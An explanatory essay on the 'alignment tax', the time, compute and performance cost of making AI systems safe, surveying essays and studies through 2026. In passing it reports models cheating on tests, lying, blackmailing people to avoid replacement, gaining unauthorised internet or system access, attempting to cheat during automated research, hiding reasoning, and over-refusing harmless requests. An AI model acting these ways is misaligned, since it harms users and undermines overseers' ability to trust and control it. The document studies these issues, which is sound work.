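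Both positions make sense given what each side expected from the race. If a narrow AGI can end the race by performing one decisive task, the only drawback that matters is the delay in building it, even if it is useless for everything else. Christiano expected early developers to have little lead time, so an aligned system would have to work for years alongside unaligned rivals, and any weakness would make its owners keep losing money or influence.

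### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has had no alignment training, into one aligned enough to release.

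Leike's example of the last was the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. His team had to collect prompts and model answers, train on them, collect people's comparisons of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, use it to train the first, and evaluate the result. The steps ran in sequence and took about nine months. With the data and code in place, the team could later do the same in three. Leike warned against assuming that the time would keep falling, because the same techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models. People will struggle to judge the answers to very hard tasks, so developers will need new infrastructure that lets AI help with the judging.

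The Arbital thesis is about time, so it is closest to the time-to-deployment tax. But Leike counts time only once there is a model to align, while Yudkowsky's careful project also loses time before that, for example by avoiding opaque components or reworking each new optimisation method. A development tax adds to Yudkowsky's delay only if the rest of the project has to wait for the work. Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That figure includes work that could have been done in parallel, so it doesn't imply a delay of 5–20%.

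Which kind of tax matters most depends on what the AI is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can switch easily. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he acknowledged that the products differed in other ways. An AI that does alignment research can bear a much higher performance tax because it has no customers to lose. If the research would normally take computing power worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Delays would still matter, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind.

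Leike suggested expressing lost performance as the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and pick the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. He calculated that four attempts on 10% of tasks would be a 40% tax, but a reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, which reposted part of his essay, noticed that this counted all four attempts as extra. The unaligned model also makes one attempt, so the tax is 30%.

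A need for extra computing power can in turn be expressed as a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that effective computing power, which combines better hardware with more efficient algorithms, doubles every six months. A method that needs k times as much of it then delays a project by 6 × log₂(k) months.

| Computing power needed, compared with an unaligned system | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 25 days |
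| 1.5 times | 3.5 months |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 8 times | 18 months |
| 16 times | 2 years |

In the earlier race example, the leader was six months ahead and safety took eighteen months. On these assumptions, the leader could use a method that doubled its computing cost without falling behind, but the eighteen-month delay is equivalent to an eightfold cost. If computing power doubled only once a year, all the delays in the table would be twice as long. A rich developer could also avoid some of the delay by buying more hardware. Converting a delay into a computing cost is much less reliable, because a project that is waiting for people to review results can't avoid an eighteen-month delay by using eight times as many chips.

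### A cost that rises and falls

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with the technology's capability instead of treating it as a single figure. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials, which also work for buildings much larger than the inventors had in mind. But in computer security, every advance opens new ways to attack. Many technologies have both kinds of problem, so the tax rises while people are still looking for solutions and later settles at a lower level.

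In the model, each level of capability requires a certain investment in safety. Cotton-Barratt measures both in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the tax is the ratio of safety to capability. He thinks the height of its peak matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to meet, while one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would need "very serious coordination". A peak is harder to meet if it comes suddenly or lasts a long time. The long-run level also matters, because competition has more time to weaken any agreement to meet it.

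In a sequel, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He expects a low tax for early AGI because he thinks systems about as smart as people would find it hard to build an independent power base or secretly steer a company that was watching for this. He expects earlier systems to have worked out much of the theory of alignment by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure, and this would raise the tax. Automating safety research first would lower it.

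He is not very confident about this, and one reader, Will Aldred, questioned whether the tax would come down so easily. Aldred gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people want would, by default, reason well enough about philosophy to avoid a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on something weaker, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers but can't yet be tested.

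If he is right about the peak, a careful project could build the first AGI with little delay and then face a much longer one. A low tax on early systems would also be weak evidence about the tax on the systems that matter most. However, the model measures investment, not time, and Cotton-Barratt lists serial time among its omissions. Some safety work may be impossible to start until AI reaches a certain level, and some may need time for thought. A developer could therefore spend enough on safety at every stage and still have to wait, which is the possibility the Arbital thesis concerns.

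### Concentrating the cost

Developers might also pay a high tax on only a few tasks. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, observes that people who object to expensive safety measures usually assume that the measures apply to everything an AI does. He proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. The extra money could pay for more checking while the AI works, or for a different model that developers have vetted more thoroughly. If all tasks are the same size and 1% of them cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9%. Gooen's own example is a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of tasks, which adds about 10%.

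The saving depends on knowing which tasks are dangerous. Gooen thinks some are obvious, and that developers can design their processes to keep critical work in a few places, much as companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to a bank account. But a misaligned system might do harm during a task that looked routine, so developers would still need some protection on the other 99%. The risky tasks may also be larger than average. If they made up 1% of tasks but used 20% of the computing power, a tenfold increase in the computing power they used would raise the total by 180%.

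At the illustrative rate above, needing 9% more computing power would delay a project by about 23 days, which even a short lead would cover. The delay could be much longer if the expensive agents were also slower. Gooen lists developing and deploying frontier models, the most capable ones, among the tasks that seem critical to get right, and these tasks set the pace of the race. If a step that everyone has to wait for takes ten weeks instead of one, the project loses nine weeks, even if that step uses little of the total computing power.

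## How large has the cost proved to be?

Gooen's percentages are illustrations, like most of the numbers in the debate so far, but researchers have measured the effects of alignment training on language models since 2021. Some optimists think the cost can be less than zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in 2024, argues that some alignment methods make AI more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes models less toxic and also much better at following instructions and holding a conversation. Every leading developer uses it, including some that seem to care little about alignment.

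One reader of the essay objected that people who rate answers usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. The reader expected a model trained to be only helpful to be at least as capable, and probably more so, since customers often complain about refusals. The authors replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which compares GPT-4 with a model trained for helpfulness alone.

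Another reader pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if the nearest safe system remains harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. Yudkowsky's thesis is about how much harder the safe system is to build. A project that cuts corners on safety can also use RLHF, so RLHF's benefits don't narrow the gap between that project and a careful one.

Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, was more cautiously optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was nervous, because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests, lied, and in experiments blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. Over the next six months, Anthropic's models improved greatly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike concluded that simple interventions work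 very well on current models. But he still considered the problem of aligning systems whose actions people cannot understand unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 working on tasks that are both hard to do and hard to grade, and had made little progress.

Others make the same two judgments but are less optimistic. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that alignment has improved along with capability, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

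### Lost performance

In early measurements, alignment harmed small models more than large ones. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless conversations, which did not reduce the larger models' performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them with the first study of the alignment tax. In 2022, Anthropic reported that RLHF made its large models more capable, while models with fewer than about ten billion parameters became less capable.

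OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), reported that alignment training made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension and at translating from French. The researchers reduced the decline by mixing some of the original training data back in. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Alignment training for the full-sized model used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training.

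Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One set of examples paired a short, fixed thought with a refusal, and another contained long reasoning.

| Stage of training | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests |
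|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

The short refusals lowered the model's accuracy by more than learning to reason had raised it, perhaps because they taught it to stop thinking. The result also depended on the model. With the long examples, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on a hard science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. These experiments show that crude safety training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, but Huang and colleagues' training took only 10 to 15 minutes, and a company that spends months on it should be able to do better.

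Two methods from 2026 try to prevent the losses during training itself. At each step, training changes a model's parameters in the direction that most improves some score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a small sample of general questions to find a direction r that affects general ability. If s is the proposed safety step, they replace it with

s − (s·r / r·r) r

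This removes the part of s that lies along r, so for small steps the model's performance on the sample should barely change. In practice they protect two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary safety training cut the score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9, while the new method left it at 64.0. The new method lowered the general knowledge score slightly more, from 73.5 to 70.6, compared with 72.1 after ordinary training. With the new method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only about 60% of its loss in following instructions and did worse than with ordinary training on two of the four safety tests. In a simpler version of the experiment, the method added 67 minutes to safety training. That was a 61% increase, but 67 minutes is too little time to confirm Yudkowsky's figure.

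*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the safety step only when it would damage reasoning, and describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Average ability stayed roughly level in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter model refused 22% of harmless requests, up from 5%, even after extra training to prevent this. Without the extra training, it refused 48%. The published ability scores appear to come from the version without the extra training, because its safety scores match those in the main results. These refusals make the model plainly worse for customers with harmless requests, but tests of mathematics and programming don't measure them.

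Developers can also start alignment work before a model has learned to be an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high. Asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the standard model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. Removing existing discussion of AI from the data only lowered the rate to 31%. After later assistant training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

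The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, though four points is about 8% of the standard model's score of 49%. They could train each model only once, so some of the loss may be due to chance. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, so a developer could try the method without restarting pretraining. The models were much less capable than the leading ones, and their behavior was tested by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

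*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. The newer results mostly fit that description if wrongly refused requests count as a loss.

### Does the training carry over?

A small alignment tax matters little if the model behaves well only on the test. Anthropic studied this problem after its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with a model that misbehaved in 22% of such cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

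The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations looked very different from the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Training on cases close to the test had not improved results on separate audits, and it made the test less useful for detecting misalignment. Finding the right examples therefore removed the need for most of the data, which fits Yudkowsky's later view that most of the delay comes from not knowing what works.

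This case also gives a rough idea of the time involved. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. The broader repair took about six months. Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so there was no obvious delay, but a project that could not safely use a flawed system would have had to wait for at least some of that time. Six months is Yudkowsky's threshold when the corner-cutting path takes a year. The comparison is loose because Anthropic was also making its models more capable during those months.

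By the end of 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some kinds of training carried over much better than others, but it counts against treating a good score as evidence of good behaviour everywhere. Checking is also becoming harder. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so developers increasingly need tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Yudkowsky's 2017 list of delays included such tools.

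### Delays in 2026

Alignment work can take far more calendar time than the computing power it uses suggests. If effective computing power doubles every six months, the 2% that InstructGPT's alignment training required equals about five days of growth, but Leike's team took about nine months to do the work.

Several delays in 2026 were public. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model had gained limited internet access. When training resumed, its frontier models had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

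OpenAI paused in September because it had to make sure that its models could not escape containment. The August pause is harder to classify because it coincided with a wider revision of safety rules. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, and the first affected only part of the company's training.

Anthropic staged its release mainly to limit misuse. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. This gave them time to secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers had to wait, but delaying a release need not slow development of the next model.

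Containment and alignment are hard to separate completely, because a model that reliably did what its developers intended would need less containment. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier models. The September pause does count as added time under Yudkowsky's thesis, because his careful project also spends time keeping its AI away from the internet. Two months spent preventing customers from misusing a model are less relevant.

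### Is AI making care cheaper?

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing the work needed to make systems reliable comes from software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

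The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while many of the new proofs cover narrower properties. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, AI has made proofs practical for software that nobody would have paid experts to verify. A careful project could use such proofs to build more secure containers for its models, and might then need fewer pauses like OpenAI's. But it could not prove that a model is aligned this way, because nobody has written a precise specification of what people want.

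AI can also do some of the alignment work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

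*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the full study, which used smaller models and covered ten kinds of failure. The AI's best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The AI attempted to cheat in 2.4% of the transcripts. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. People would still have to judge the AI's work on problems without a good test. A reader of Leike's essay added that many copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake, leaving no independent researcher to notice it.

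Speeding up safety work helps a careful project win only if other work speeds up less. In the earlier race, the leader was six months ahead and safety added eighteen months. If AI doubles the speed of capability work, the lead shrinks to three months, so the leader can win only if safety work takes less than three months, which requires it to become more than six times as fast. Proofs might speed up that much, and this would mainly help the careful project, since a careless one skips most of them. But both projects can use the same AI to write code and run experiments, and both can use open-source libraries that have already been verified.

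### From measured costs to the thesis

Most of these studies start with a finished model and measure how much ability it loses in a short period of further training. Yudkowsky compares two whole projects, and most of the delays on his list would not appear in a comparison of one model before and after safety training. Safety work could therefore reduce a model's accuracy by only 1% but delay the project by six months, or reduce accuracy by 30 points but take only 15 minutes.

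The safety standard in the experiments is also much lower than the thesis requires. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 3/n of similar situations. After a thousand tests, that limit is 0.3%. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about situations unlike the ones tested. Developers can currently correct a problem they discover after release in the next version, but the thesis concerns a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

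Better scores don't necessarily mean that a model meets the higher standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain. The extra time and resources that safety requires also depend on how much risk a developer accepts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, a project can do a little extra work for some safety or much more work for greater safety, and no single experiment will show how much extra work safety requires.

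The measured losses could mislead in either direction. Huang and colleagues used quick training, so their results probably exaggerate what a competent company would lose, and Anthropic's early results suggest that larger models may lose less. But methods that work while people can read a model's reasoning may fail once people can't read it. None of these studies tested the thesis directly by giving two teams the same ideas and computing power, requiring only one of them to meet a demanding safety standard, and recording when each finished.
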